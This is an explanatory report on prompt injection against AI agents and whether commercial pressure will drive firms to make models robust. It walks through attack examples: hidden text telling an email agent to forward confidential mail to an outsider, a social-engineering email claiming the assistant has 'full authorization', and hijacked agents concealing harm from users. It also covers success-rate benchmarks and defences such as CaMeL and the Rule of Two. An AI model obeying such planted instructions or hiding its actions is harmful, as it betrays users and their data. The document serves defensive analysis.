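# Prompt injection in AI agents and the commercial pressure for adversarial robustness

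## What prompt injection is and how resistance to it is measured

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model, an AI system that generates text. The attacker puts instructions into material that the model should treat as data, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as though they came from the user. When the software can only chat, the usual result is a wrong or embarrassing answer. An AI agent can do much more harm because it is a language model connected to tools, which let it take actions such as browsing, sending email, making payments or running code. A hijacked agent takes those actions for the attacker, using the user's accounts and money.

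AI companies now sell agents to the public and to businesses, so prompt injection has become a commercial problem as well as a technical one. Some people argue that nobody will give a bank account to software that a stranger's email can take over, so companies will have to build agents that withstand determined attackers, which AI safety researchers also want. Others expect companies to restrict what agents may do, or to leave users with the losses. The pressure on companies depends partly on how often the attack works, and the published figures on that are easy to misread.

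### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model receives a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The sequence contains the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the earlier conversation and any document the user wants summarised. Developers put markers between these parts and train the model to give the developer's and the user's words more weight than the words of a web page. But the markers are also tokens, the weighting is a learned tendency, and no component prevents text in a document from steering what the model does next. A rule against such steering would be hard even to state, because the document has to influence the output for the model to summarise it.

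An agent runs a language model in a loop. The model writes a request in a fixed format, for example to open the inbox. An ordinary program recognises the format, opens the inbox and appends the contents to the model's input. The model then processes the longer input and writes either another request or its final answer to the user. Every email, page or file that the agent opens is added to the same input as the user's request, so its author has written part of what the model processes.

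### An attack step by step

*Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*, a post by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives a typical example of prompt injection. A user asks an agent to read recent emails and draft replies to any meeting requests. The agent calls its mail tool, and the program adds the messages to the model's input. One message, disguised as a vendor's inquiry, contains white text that a person would not see but the model receives. The text is an instruction to forward every email containing the word "confidential" to an outside address before drafting the replies.

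If the attack works, the model outputs a request to search the mailbox for that word, then a request to forward the results. The program carries out both because the user deliberately gave the agent permission to read and send mail. Then the agent goes back to the meeting requests, writes the drafts and reports that they are ready. The attacker has stolen no password and exploited no bug in the mail software.

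Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who ran a large public competition in attacking agents, point out that users tend to see only an agent's final response, so an attack can be concealed from them. Gray Swan, the security company behind the competition, counted an attack as successful only if the agent did the harm and also hid it from the user (Dziemian, 2026, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*). Attacks succeeded against all 13 models in the competition, and security researchers have hijacked commercial products in similar ways.

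### Who attacks and who is harmed

Prompt injection is older than AI agents. In May 2022 Jonathan Cefalu of the security firm Preamble reported it to OpenAI as "command injection". A Twitter user wrote of "prompt injection" the same month, and the software developer Simon Willison popularised that name in September. In these early cases the attacker was the user. For example, a translation service puts an instruction to translate into French in front of whatever the user types. The user types a sentence telling the model to disregard that instruction and print something else, and the model prints it. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) described the indirect form, in which a third party plants the instructions in a web page, email, file or tool result that the model processes for its user. The paper demonstrated the attack against several systems, including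 GPT-4.

The difference between prompt injection and jailbreaking matters commercially, though people often use "jailbreaking" for both. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model break its developer's rules, for instance to get instructions for a weapon.

| Attack | Who writes the hostile text | What it overrides | Who is mainly harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The user | The developer's rules for the model | Third parties, and the developer's reputation |
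| Direct prompt injection | The user | The instructions of the business that runs the product | That business |
| Indirect prompt injection | A third party | The user's request | The user, or the user's employer |

Prompt injection by a third party harms the customer, for example by making an agent forward a company's confidential mail, whereas a user who jailbreaks a model gets what he wanted and will not ask for a refund. Anthropic made the same distinction in its February 2026 system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) for Claude Opus 4.6. It dropped direct attacks from its reporting on agents because they involve a malicious user, and used "prompt injection" without a qualifier for third-party attacks, which is what the term means in most discussion of agents.

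### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

SQL injection is an older, related problem with a dependable remedy. Many websites build database commands in a language called SQL, and a careless one pastes a visitor's input straight into the command. A visitor who types a quotation mark and then his own command into the name field can end the data early and make the database run the rest. To prevent this, the programmer sends the database a command with a blank in it and sends the visitor's input separately. The database then never interprets the input as a command, whatever characters it contains.

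The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises on computer security, warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection was. A database can keep commands and data apart because its designers defined which is which. A language model does not make this distinction, because it receives everything as one input and predicts the next token from all of it. The NCSC advised organisations to concentrate on reducing the risk and the damage.

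This argument is persuasive about guarantees, but only testing can show how rare training can make successful attacks. The argument also applies only to the model. The ordinary program that carries out the model's requests can still block a payment, so engineers distinguish model-level robustness, which is resistance from the model's own training, from system-level defence, which is protection outside the model such as permissions, isolation, filters and spending limits.

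### Ordinary failure and deliberate failure

When resistance to prompt injection isn't guaranteed, the acceptable failure rate depends on whether someone is trying to make the system fail. Consumer-grade reliability is a failure rate that is acceptable in ordinary use, when nobody is trying to cause failures. Attacker-grade robustness is a failure rate that stays acceptably low against adaptive attackers, who keep trying and change their attacks based on how the system responds.

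If an agent mishandles one email in a thousand in ordinary use, the failures occur more or less at random and most do little harm, such as a misfiled newsletter or a clumsy reply that the user rewrites. An attacker, however, looks for wording that triggers the failure and then sends only that wording. The average failure rate on ordinary email is therefore a poor guide to how often an attack will succeed.

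An attacker can also spread his attempts over many victims. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 notes that a single hostile passage on a public web page can compromise any agent that processes it, without the attacker having to pick a target. Anthropic reported an attack success rate of about 1% for that model's browser extension and called it a meaningful risk. If that rate held for a page that 10,000 agents visit, the attacker could expect to hijack about 100 of them.

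### What happens when the attacker tries again

An attack success rate can be measured per attempt or per scenario. The per-attempt rate is the share of tries in which the attacker gets the action he wanted. The per-scenario rate is the share of test situations in which at least one try worked, so it rises with the number of tries. The same model can therefore look far safer in a product announcement that gives the per-attempt rate than in one that gives the per-scenario rate.

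Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark tests agents that use tools. Thousands of expert red teamers, people who attack a system to find its faults, developed the attacks in an open arena, and Gray Swan selected those that had worked against several models. The attacks try to make the agent leak confidential information, pursue a competing goal, produce prohibited content, or take prohibited actions such as unauthorised payments. The benchmark estimates the chance that an attacker has succeeded at least once after one, ten and a hundred attempts, which shows how that chance rises with repeated attempts.

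Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* (November 2025) included a chart of how often prompt injection attacks succeeded against different models. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, listed the rates for Opus 4.5 as 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. These were the best results on the chart. The rates for Google's Gemini 3 Pro were 12.5%, 60.7% and 92.0%. Willison acknowledged the progress, but he advised developers to keep assuming that a motivated attacker will get through, because attacks still succeeded about one time in twenty with a single attempt and one time in three with ten.

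One way to judge the 63% figure is to compare it with what would happen if every attempt had the same chance *p* of success, independently of the others. The chance that *k* attempts all fail would be (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 4.7%, the formula gives 38% after ten attempts, which is not far from the measured value, and 99% after a hundred, which is far above the measured 63%.

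| Attempts | Measured, Claude Opus 4.5 | Equal and independent chances | 37% of scenarios immune, 7.5% chance per attempt in the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% | 63% |

The attempts are not independent because scenarios differ in difficulty. An attacker who has failed fifty times is probably facing a hard scenario, so his next attempt is less likely to succeed than his first was. The last column of the table shows a simplified version of this, which assumes that the model never fails in 37% of scenarios and fails 7.5% of the time in the others, for an average of 4.7%. Those two numbers are set to match the first and last measurements, so only the value for ten attempts tests the idea, and it is within half a percentage point of the measured rate. Other mixtures would fit about as well, and the data do not show that any scenario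 is immune. A thousand attempts might well have pushed the rate past 63%.

Other tests show the same clustering. In one that Anthropic described in February 2026, an attacker program tried ten hostile passages in each of 389 web-browsing scenarios. Against Claude Opus 4.5, when it reasoned at length before acting and had no extra safeguards, 6.4% of the attempts succeeded. If each attempt had independently had that chance of success, the program would have broken about 48% of the scenarios, but it broke 18.8%. This clustering helps defenders somewhat, because developers can look for the few weak spots that account for much of the danger. It also means that the success rate for one attempt is not enough to calculate the rate for a hundred.

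A second complication, which most retellings miss, is that the 63% very probably mixes indirect injection with direct injection and jailbreaks. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reports the benchmark twice, once for indirect injection alone and once for all three kinds of attack, and notes that success rates were higher across the board in the combined version. Its ranking for the combined version, with Anthropic's three models ahead of the rest, matches the chart in the announcement. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported the figures as prompt injection results without saying which attacks they cover. Anthropic later published the indirect part separately, after correcting grading errors, and the attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 was 16.5% after a hundred attempts. It is unclear how much of the drop comes from leaving out the direct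 attacks and how much from the new grading, and the indirect part has only 19 scenarios. The 16.5% is still the more relevant number for somebody who wants an agent to sort email, though that rate would be too high for an agent with access to a bank account.

Even the hundred-attempt figure describes a fairly passive attacker, because the attacks come from a fixed collection. Anthropic warns that a model can do well against known attacks and remain open to new ones, so it also uses Shade, a Gray Swan program that learns from earlier attempts to improve its attacks. But a score of zero on such a test may only mean that the attacker was too weak. In November 2025, Shade never succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 200 attempts at each scenario when the model operated a computer through its screen and reasoned at length first. Anthropic and Gray Swan then built a stronger version. By February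 2026, it had broken the same model in the same mode in 78.6% of scenarios within 200 attempts, and 28.0% of single attempts succeeded.

Anthropic defends its products by arguing that the stronger attacker has advantages that real ones lack. It trains directly against the test scenarios, its hostile text is always placed where the model can find it, and nobody notices the 200 attempts. This argument is reasonable for a company that monitors its agents closely. It is weaker for email, where anyone can write to an address at almost no cost and an attacker can practise beforehand on his own copy of the product.

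Later models have overtaken Claude Opus 4.5. By July 2026 Anthropic had retired the Agent Red Teaming benchmark because its models scored at or near the top. On a replacement with new scenarios and new attacks, the attack success rate against Claude Opus 5 was 2.0% within 15 attempts. The two tests are too different for that figure to be compared with the 16.5%, let alone the 63%.

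## The case that agents force firms to build for attackers

When a stranger's email hijacks an agent, the person harmed is usually the customer paying for the agent. The argument that companies will have to build for determined attackers starts from that fact. Nobody appears to have published the whole argument, so this section reconstructs it from parts that AI lab staff, software vendors and forum writers have put forward separately.

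Boaz Barak, a Harvard professor who also works on OpenAI's alignment team, comes closest to stating this case, but he does so to reject it. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (Windows on Theory, 2025) considers the view that safety will take care of itself because people will spend whatever it takes once AI systems do critical work. Barak sees some truth in this. He expects safety to become essential to usefulness as models turn into agents, and attacks to move from academic papers into the real world. But he objects that markets adapt more slowly than AI advances.

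In its strongest form the argument has six steps.

1. An agent earns its price by acting for the customer, so the customer has to give it access to things such as a bank card, a mailbox or a code repository.
2. Outsiders want the same access. Each extension of it raises both what an attacker can gain and what the customer can lose.
3. In a jailbreak the customer is the attacker and does not want the model to resist. In prompt injection the customer is the victim, so he wants resistance and will pay for it.
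4. Attackers adapt and try again, so a failure rate that is tolerable in ordinary use will not protect him. He needs attacker-grade robustness.
5. A company cannot avoid the problem by withholding access, because customers would move to a rival whose agent does more. It cannot leave the losses with customers either, because they would stop trusting agents with anything valuable.
6. Companies that want to sell capable agents must therefore make resistance to determined attackers a product requirement, and in doing so they meet a standard that AI safety researchers also want.

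If this is right, donors who fund safety research could leave much of the work on adversarial robustness to companies. Funders have sometimes given robustness low priority, but for other reasons. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a call for proposals in technical AI safety, expressed more interest in how models misbehave when nobody is attacking them than in security. It also preferred research on rules that developers train into a model, because these are better evidence of what developers can instil than rules in a prompt, which prompt injection work usually studies. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) ranked adversarial robustness below other work because researchers had already studied it heavily with only modest progress.

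### The customer as victim

The third step is the central one. *Prompt injection vs jailbreak*, a blog post by the software vendor Archestra, argues that a company can ban a user who jailbreaks its model, because he types the attack from his own account, but the author of a hostile web page has no account to ban, and the account the company can see belongs to the victim.

Resistance to jailbreaks protects a company from scandal and regulators, which is reason enough for the large laboratories to spend heavily on it, but customers experience it mostly as refusals. The forum post *AI safety has 12 months left* (2026) describes users revolting against "overly preachy models" and safety becoming an obstacle to winning the market. It calls the case for selling safety to businesses before agents "debatable at best". Resistance to prompt injection is easier to sell, since a model that ignores a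 stranger's instructions does more of what the customer asked.

Staff at AI labs present resistance to prompt injection as a selling point. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, Boris Cherny, the creator of its coding agent Claude Code, wrote that the model's resistance to prompt injection excited him more than any of its evaluation scores, a remark that Willison reproduced. He would be unlikely to promote the model's refusals to customers in the same way. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, has said that the company wants users to be able to trust its agent and is "investing heavily" in automated attacks and training to achieve this, as Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*. Both men have products to sell, so their statements are better evidence of what companies think customers want than of how much the companies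 spend.

But some attacks also harm people other than the customer. In July 2026 Willison described an attack by Håkon Måløy on Copilot for Word, Microsoft's writing assistant. Hidden instructions in a source document could make the assistant alter the user's draft and copy the same instructions into it, which would expose the next person who used that draft as a source. A customer will pay to protect his own documents but has much less reason to pay to protect strangers, so even a perfectly informed customer would buy too little resistance to an attack that spreads.

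### What access to money, email and code changes

The more an agent can access, the lower its failure rate must be to make attacks unprofitable. Suppose an attempt costs the attacker one cent and a success brings him $200. The attack is profitable as long as its chance of success is above one in 20,000. Against an agent that resists 999 attempts in 1,000, he still gets back an average of 20 cents for each cent he spends. If the agent could only leak a mailing list worth a dollar, the attack would stop being profitable once its chance of success fell to one in 100.

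AI systems can also misbehave badly when nobody is attacking them, as Rescorla (2026) notes in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, and so far such accidents seem to have done more damage than attacks. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) rebuilt reported agent incidents offline, each with a control that lacked only the cause blamed for the incident, and reproduced the reported harm in 89% of 108 replications. Most of the incidents with real-world harm had no attacker; the agent missed an ordinary hazard while doing its task. Agents based on five current models repeated these mistakes in 18% to 33% of runs. Defences against prompt injection did not apply because there was no injected instruction to find, but a warning that named the hazard reduced harm for all five models.

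This weakens the fourth step, at least for now. A company whose customers complain about accidents will fix accidents first, which requires consumer-grade reliability. But the record comes from a period when few people let agents handle much money, so it is weak evidence of how attackers will behave when more people do.

### A model of the company's choice

The two replies in the fifth step can be put into a short formula. A company's yearly profit from an agent is roughly

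profit = V(a) − s·n·p(r)·L(a) − C(r)

Here *a* is the access that the company gives the agent, and V(a) is what the product earns before losses and security costs. The company puts effort *r* into robustness, which costs C(r). Attackers make *n* attempts a year, a share p(r) of them succeed, and each success causes a loss of L(a). The company bears a share *s* of the losses, through refunds for example, and its customers bear the rest.

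Take an illustrative case with one million attempts a year and a loss of $200 per success.

| | 1% of attempts succeed | 0.1% of attempts succeed | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 10,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Total losses | $2,000,000 | $200,000 | $1,800,000 |
| Company's part, if it bears a tenth | $200,000 | $20,000 | $180,000 |

If users bear all the losses, the improvement saves them $1.8 million. If the company bears a tenth, the company saves only $180,000. An improvement that costs $500,000 therefore saves more than it costs overall, but the company loses money on it unless its share of the losses, *s*, is at least 28%. In general, a company keeps spending until the next dollar avoids only a dollar of its own losses. If it bears a tenth of the losses, it stops when another dollar would still save ten dollars overall.

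So the argument needs *s* to be large. But a company can bear losses without refunding them, because customers who expect to be robbed will pay less for the product or not buy it. If a company refunds a tenth of losses and customers take half of their own expected losses into account when they decide what to pay, the company effectively bears 55%, and the improvement is worth $990,000 to it. If customers took all of their expected losses into account, the company would bear everything even if no law required it to. The strongest version of the argument therefore depends more on informed customers than on liability, and who bears the losses in practice is an empirical question.

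Two formal models suggest that even this channel passes on only part of the incentive to make models safer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses one company that provides a model to several competing businesses. The provider pays nothing when the model causes an accident, but it still gains from making the model safer because the businesses will pay a higher fee for access. The fee is set by bargaining, however, so the provider collects only part of the value it creates and may invest too little. The businesses generally invest more than would maximise the industry's total profit. This matters for prompt injection because the provider does most of the training that makes a model robust. The paper considers accidents such as toxic output and unqualified advice, which grow in proportion to use, and sets catastrophic risks aside. Harm from an attacker who searches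 for weak spots could follow a quite different pattern.

*Delegation Rights* (2026) reaches a related result about agents that operate their users' accounts. Giving control to users instead of platforms strengthens the incentive to invest in agents, but the agent's maker still gets only a fraction of the benefit of reducing risk unless liability, payments or certification make up the difference.

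The argument also holds only if restricting the agent's access is expensive. If the company caps payments so that the average loss falls from $200 to $20, total losses at the original 1% success rate again fall by $1.8 million, without any improvement in the model. If the product earns $24 million a year, the cap is cheaper than the $500,000 improvement unless it loses the company more than about 2% of that income. Security advisers already favour controls of this kind. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026) quotes guidance from specialists at Amazon's cloud business and the SANS Institute, a training body, that "the model is never the control". *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) recommends building agents for one application, because current methods cannot protect general-purpose ones.

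Proponents can answer that robustness brings in revenue as well as preventing losses, because it lets a company offer access that it would otherwise have to withhold. Anthropic said in November 2025 that its progress on prompt injection had informed its decision to open its browser extension to all subscribers on its Max plan. According to *SecPO* (2026), which proposes a training method against prompt injection, the risk has held back the deployment of agents. The chief executive of Indusface makes the prediction in the headline of Business Standard's *Security will become a prerequisite for scaling AI*, though his company sells security. If a lower success rate allowed a payments feature worth $1 million a year, that income would be much larger than the $180,000 saving. But this too depends on who bears the losses, because a company that bore none, and whose customers did not notice theirs,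 could launch the payments feature without improving the model.

### What the effort buys

The model assumes that more effort lowers the success rate, which isn't guaranteed. Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH in Stockholm ran two automated attack tools against the same small model, Help Net Security reported in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* (2026). One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers retrained one copy of the model on each collection and then tried three new attacks. At worst, attackers hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks, against 11 of 40 for the other. The larger collection also produced the weaker defence in three of the team's four setups.

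The researchers attribute this to the attack tool, which keeps rewording any trick that works, so the model trains on thousands of versions of a few attacks. The test covered only 40 tasks, and simple attacks had already succeeded on all of them against the unprotected model. Still, the number of attacks a company reports using in training may reflect how much it spent rather than how well its model is protected, and a customer could hardly tell the difference.

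Real improvements in robustness may cost less than the laboratories' budgets suggest. *SecPO* reports that its model is as secure as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, although it is at least a hundred times smaller and has none of GPT-5.5's proprietary defences. It also reports that the most successful of three adaptive attacks worked 13.3% of the time against its model, compared with 94.0% for an earlier defence. If other teams confirm these results, a company might find robustness worth buying even when it bears only a small share of the losses.

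Another risk is that companies will spend on whatever they can charge for. flyingpenguin's *Unstoppable AI as the Business Model*, a critical blog post, points out that a filter for hostile prompts brings in subscription revenue, while a rule that blocks a dangerous action has to be set up only once. Commercial pressure could then create a market for filters without changing the models much.

### Reputation and attackers who move

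The formula leaves out damage to reputation, which could be the larger cost. Suppose one successful attack in 10,000 becomes a news story, and each story costs the company $2 million in lost business. In the example, a 1% success rate leads to one story a year on average, and a 0.1% rate leads to one every ten years. The improvement then saves an expected $1.8 million a year, ten times what it saves on refunds. The one-in-10,000 and $2 million figures are illustrative, and the conclusion is very sensitive to them.

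Also, attacks hurt a company's reputation only if they become public. The Gray Swan competition showed that a hijacked agent can hide what it did, so many victims will never know whom to blame. And if every company's agent is about equally easy to hijack, customers have no safer product to switch to after a scandal. In a passage that Willison quoted, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in August 2025 that no agent was secure against these attacks and that most developers were "just pretending" the problem did not exist.

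Attackers who choose their targets put extra pressure on the firm with the weakest product. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) notes that when one organisation improves its security, it may make others more attractive to attack. Suppose two companies each face a million attempts a year, of which 1% succeed, and each loses $2 million. One company cuts the attackers' success rate to 0.1%, and half of its attackers move to the other. The improved company's losses fall to $100,000, and its rival's rise to $3 million. The rival now has a strong reason to catch up, which supports the case that firms must build for attackers. But total losses have fallen by only $0.9 million, half as much as if no attackers had moved.

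How much attackers move between targets depends on the method. Someone who plants text on a public page doesn't need to pick a target, but other attackers do. The researcher Ayush Paul, whose work Willison described in July 2026, used a website to trick Claude into revealing a user's name, home city and employer. The site showed its trap only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude.

### The precedent of web browsers

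Browsers are the closest precedent, since they also open pages written by strangers, for users whom an attack would harm. Browser makers did come to build for attackers. In 1995, Netscape offered a bug bounty, or payment for reports of flaws, on a test version of its browser. Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, began paying bounties in 2004, Google in 2010 and Microsoft in 2013. The other large investment was sandboxing, which gives the part of the browser that processes pages very few rights. An attacker who exploits a flaw in that part still cannot read the user's files or install software without finding a second flaw. Microsoft shipped a limited form of sandboxing with Internet Explorer 7 on Windows Vista, and Google built Chrome around it in 2008.

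Browser makers' motives for improving security were largely commercial, although hardly anyone paid for a browser and the makers' licences disclaimed responsibility for losses. Microsoft had Windows to protect, and after the worms of 2001 damaged its standing with business customers, Bill Gates told staff in January 2002 to put security ahead of new features. In June 2004 the US government's computer emergency team listed switching browsers among the ways to avoid attacks on Internet Explorer. Firefox took a growing share of the market over the following years, though its tabs and pop-up blocking also attracted people. Google earned its money from search and advertising, so it gained when people felt safe doing more on the web. Its launch announcement for Chrome said that isolating tabs protected against crashes as well as rogue sites, so ordinary reliability helped justify the investment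 in security. Mozilla's motives were more mixed, because it had a public mission as well as income from search companies.

In the model's terms, browser makers bore almost none of the direct losses but invested anyway, because they had rivals and a larger business that depended on trust. This is decent evidence that reputation can motivate firms as liability would. It is weaker evidence for the sixth step, because sandboxing is a system-level defence. Browser makers kept fixing flaws in the code that processes pages, but they assumed attackers would find more and limited what a successful attack could reach.

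Agents may be harder to contain in this way. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, told Nolan that traditional browsers treat the web as untrusted by default, whereas browsers with agents allow content "to shape behavior, not just be displayed". A browser can keep a web page from accessing the user's mailbox, but customers buy agents partly to read pages and send emails about them. If isolation reduces an agent's usefulness more than it reduced a browser's, companies have more reason to improve the model itself.

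The precedent also bears on Barak's objection about time. Thirteen years passed between Netscape's first bounty and the release of Chrome, and Firefox did not sandbox web pages on all the main desktop systems until about a decade after that. Barak's own comparison is with aviation, which took 50 years to cut deaths per passenger-kilometre about a hundredfold, even though airlines and customers both wanted safety. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Windows on Theory, 2026), he judged that models were becoming better aligned as they became more capable, but not fast enough to match the higher stakes. He listed adversarial robustness among the problems still not fully solved.

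## The case that firms will limit what agents can do instead

The argument that companies must build agents that resist attackers depends on customers leaving any company that withholds access from its agents. One reply is that most customers would never have to choose between leaving and going without that access, because a company can assume that some attacks will succeed and limit what attackers gain. The agent can still read email and pay bills, but it cannot send the whole mailbox to a stranger or empty the account, even if an attacker tricks the model into trying. On this view, a company can sell useful agents long before its models reliably resist attackers, and may never need them to.

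### The customer-service comparison

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) describes this approach, though the company also trains its models to resist injections. In the post, Thomas Shadwell and Adrian Spânu write that early prompt injections were blunt commands, which models often obeyed if they had not been trained against them. They say the attacks that work best now resemble social engineering, which means deceiving a person into giving help or access.

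The post reproduces an email that outside researchers reported to OpenAI in 2025. It reads like a colleague's note about a staff restructuring, but partway down it includes a claim that the reader's assistant has "full authorization" to fetch employee profiles and an instruction to submit the details to a "compliance validation system". In testing, the attack succeeded 50% of the time when a user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails about a new employee process. A filter on incoming text would have to recognise that the email is a lie, often without the context needed to do so.

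Companies already limit what employees can do when customers may try to manipulate them. A customer-service worker can hand out refunds and gift cards, and some customers will lie or make threats to get them. The employer gives the worker rules but expects him to be fooled now and then, so its software caps refunds and flags suspicious emails. OpenAI recommends giving an agent the controls a human worker would have in its place.

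OpenAI decides where to put controls using source-sink analysis, a standard method in software security. A source is any way for an attacker to influence the system, such as an incoming email. A sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending data to an outside address. An attack needs both, so a defender who cannot block malicious input from every source can restrict the sinks.

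One such guard, Safe Url, is designed to detect when the agent is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation, for instance inside a web address. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way. OpenAI says that most attacks it knows of fail earlier, because training makes the agent refuse, and that Safe Url handles the rest. It gives no figures for either claim.

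In the post, OpenAI expects a "maximally intelligent" model to resist social engineering better than a person would, but adds that this is "not always feasible or cost-effective depending on the application". This concession, from a company with strong models of its own, suggests that OpenAI will rely on the model's resistance where it is cost-effective and use ordinary software elsewhere.

### Taking away one capability

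Some designs prevent an agent from holding a dangerous combination of powers. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) named the three that together make data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An agent that reads private mail and hostile web pages but has no way to communicate externally cannot send the mail to an attacker.

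Willison is deeply suspicious of products that promise to detect hostile text. He writes that their sellers claim to catch 95% of attacks, which is a failing grade in web security. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives him some support. It tested ten defences against a program that rewrites its attack after each round, using only the last version's success rate. On an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, five defences kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero, but only Progent also held up against the adaptive attacks. Progent restricts the agent's tool calls to those needed for the user's request. PIGuard, a filter, stopped every fixed attack, but the adaptive attacks succeeded in 28.0% of cases. GPT-4o-mini is an old and small model, so the result is better evidence about filters than about current agents.

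Vendors have mostly responded by limiting what their agents can do. Willison lists more than a dozen products from which researchers showed they could steal data, and he reports that the vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the route through which the data could leave. But users can now connect tools from different makers to one agent, in which case no single vendor controls whether the dangerous combination arises.

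The trifecta concerns stolen data, and an agent with a bank card can do damage without leaking anything. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers that case as well. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of these properties:

- it processes untrustworthy input;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change something or communicate externally.

Paying a bill counts as changing something, so the rule applies to an agent that a stranger tricks into paying him. Meta adapted the idea from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, whose own rule forbids code that combines untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privileges.

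Meta's example is an email assistant that has all three properties, so a spam message can make it gather private mail and send it to an attacker. The developer can prevent this by removing any one of the properties. If the assistant reads only messages from trusted senders, the hostile text never reaches it. If it runs in a test environment without real data, there is no private mail to steal. If it can write only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft, the stolen mail isn't sent to the attacker. An agent can also change configuration during a session. For example, it can browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

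When a task needs all three properties at once, Meta requires supervision, usually human approval. Meta admits that people may confirm a warning blindly. An approval prompt also moves some of the blame to the person who clicks. Meta presents the rule as a temporary measure "until robustness research allows us to reliably detect and refuse prompt injection", so it does not treat limits as a permanent substitute for better models.

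### Planning before reading

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, gives the agent more freedom by controlling where each piece of data may go. Debenedetti and colleagues introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), building on a two-model pattern that Willison proposed in 2023. In *CaMeLoT* (2026), Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues illustrate it with a plan that finds Bob's email address in a chat channel and sends him a message about a meeting.

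1. A planning model receives the user's request but none of the untrusted data. It writes a short program that reads the channel, extracts Bob's address and sends "Meeting at 3pm" to it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes every tool call itself.
3. To extract the address, the interpreter passes the messages to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and must answer in a fixed format, here an email address.
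4. The interpreter tags each value with its origin and with who may read it.
5. Before a tool runs, the interpreter applies a security rule, a small function that checks the tool, its inputs and their tags and then allows or denies the call.

An instruction hidden in the channel never reaches the planning model, so it cannot add a step to the plan. It can still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, and separating the models does not prevent this. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes another case, where hidden text makes the quarantined model quote the user's notes in a reply the plan was already going to send. The tags and rules exist to stop such calls, and much of CaMeL's protection comes from them. When researchers reran CaMeL for *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) with the rules switched off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category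 succeeded. With the rules on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks.

Measurements of how much these limits reduce the tasks an agent completes vary widely. Debenedetti and colleagues used AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks in which some of the data agents read contains attacks. In the revised version of their paper, an agent using CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. In tests for *Kairos* (2026), CaMeL cut the attack success rate from 28.3% to 0.4%, but the agent finished only 40.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 87.0% when undefended. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against an adapted version of CaMeL, which completed 29 of 97 ordinary tasks.

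Both of the later papers promote rival defences, which left little reason to tune CaMeL carefully. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to several cooperating agents, identifies tool documentation as one thing that needs tuning. An ordinary agent can work out the structure of a tool's output by looking at it, but CaMeL's planning model has to write code for that output before any exists. Someone must therefore document the format of every tool's output in advance, as Debenedetti and colleagues also did. A company may lose under a tenth of its agent's tasks if it prepares its tools well, and half or more if it doesn't. AgentDojo is also a fairly easy test. On the more open-ended tasks of *AgentDyn* (2026), the GPT-4o agent completed far fewer tasks with any of the tested defences than with none.

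### The same design on a computer screen

CaMeL suits tools with a clear meaning, such as "send email". Many agents operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, and a click may log in, delete a file or open a hostile site, depending on what is under the pointer. These agents normally look at the screen before each action, but the screen may show untrusted content, which CaMeL's planning model must not see.

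Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, got round this by making the planner write the whole plan beforehand, with a branch for each situation it expects. During the task, a quarantined model describes the screen, and a further check answers a yes-or-no question about the description, such as whether a cookie banner is visible. The interpreter then follows the matching branch. The plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo's tasks.

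The researchers tested the method on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks. Of 109 tasks that an undefended agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do, the protected agent completed 28% in a single attempt and 57% in at least one of five. The headline figure of 57% applies only if something can pick the successful plan out of the five. That may be reasonable for formatting a spreadsheet, where someone can discard the bad copies, but not for making payments, where later attempts can't recover money already sent to the wrong person.

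The protected agent used about 1.9 times as many tokens as the undefended one, which few customers would notice. Fides, a related design that consults the planner again at every step, used 29.6 times as many.

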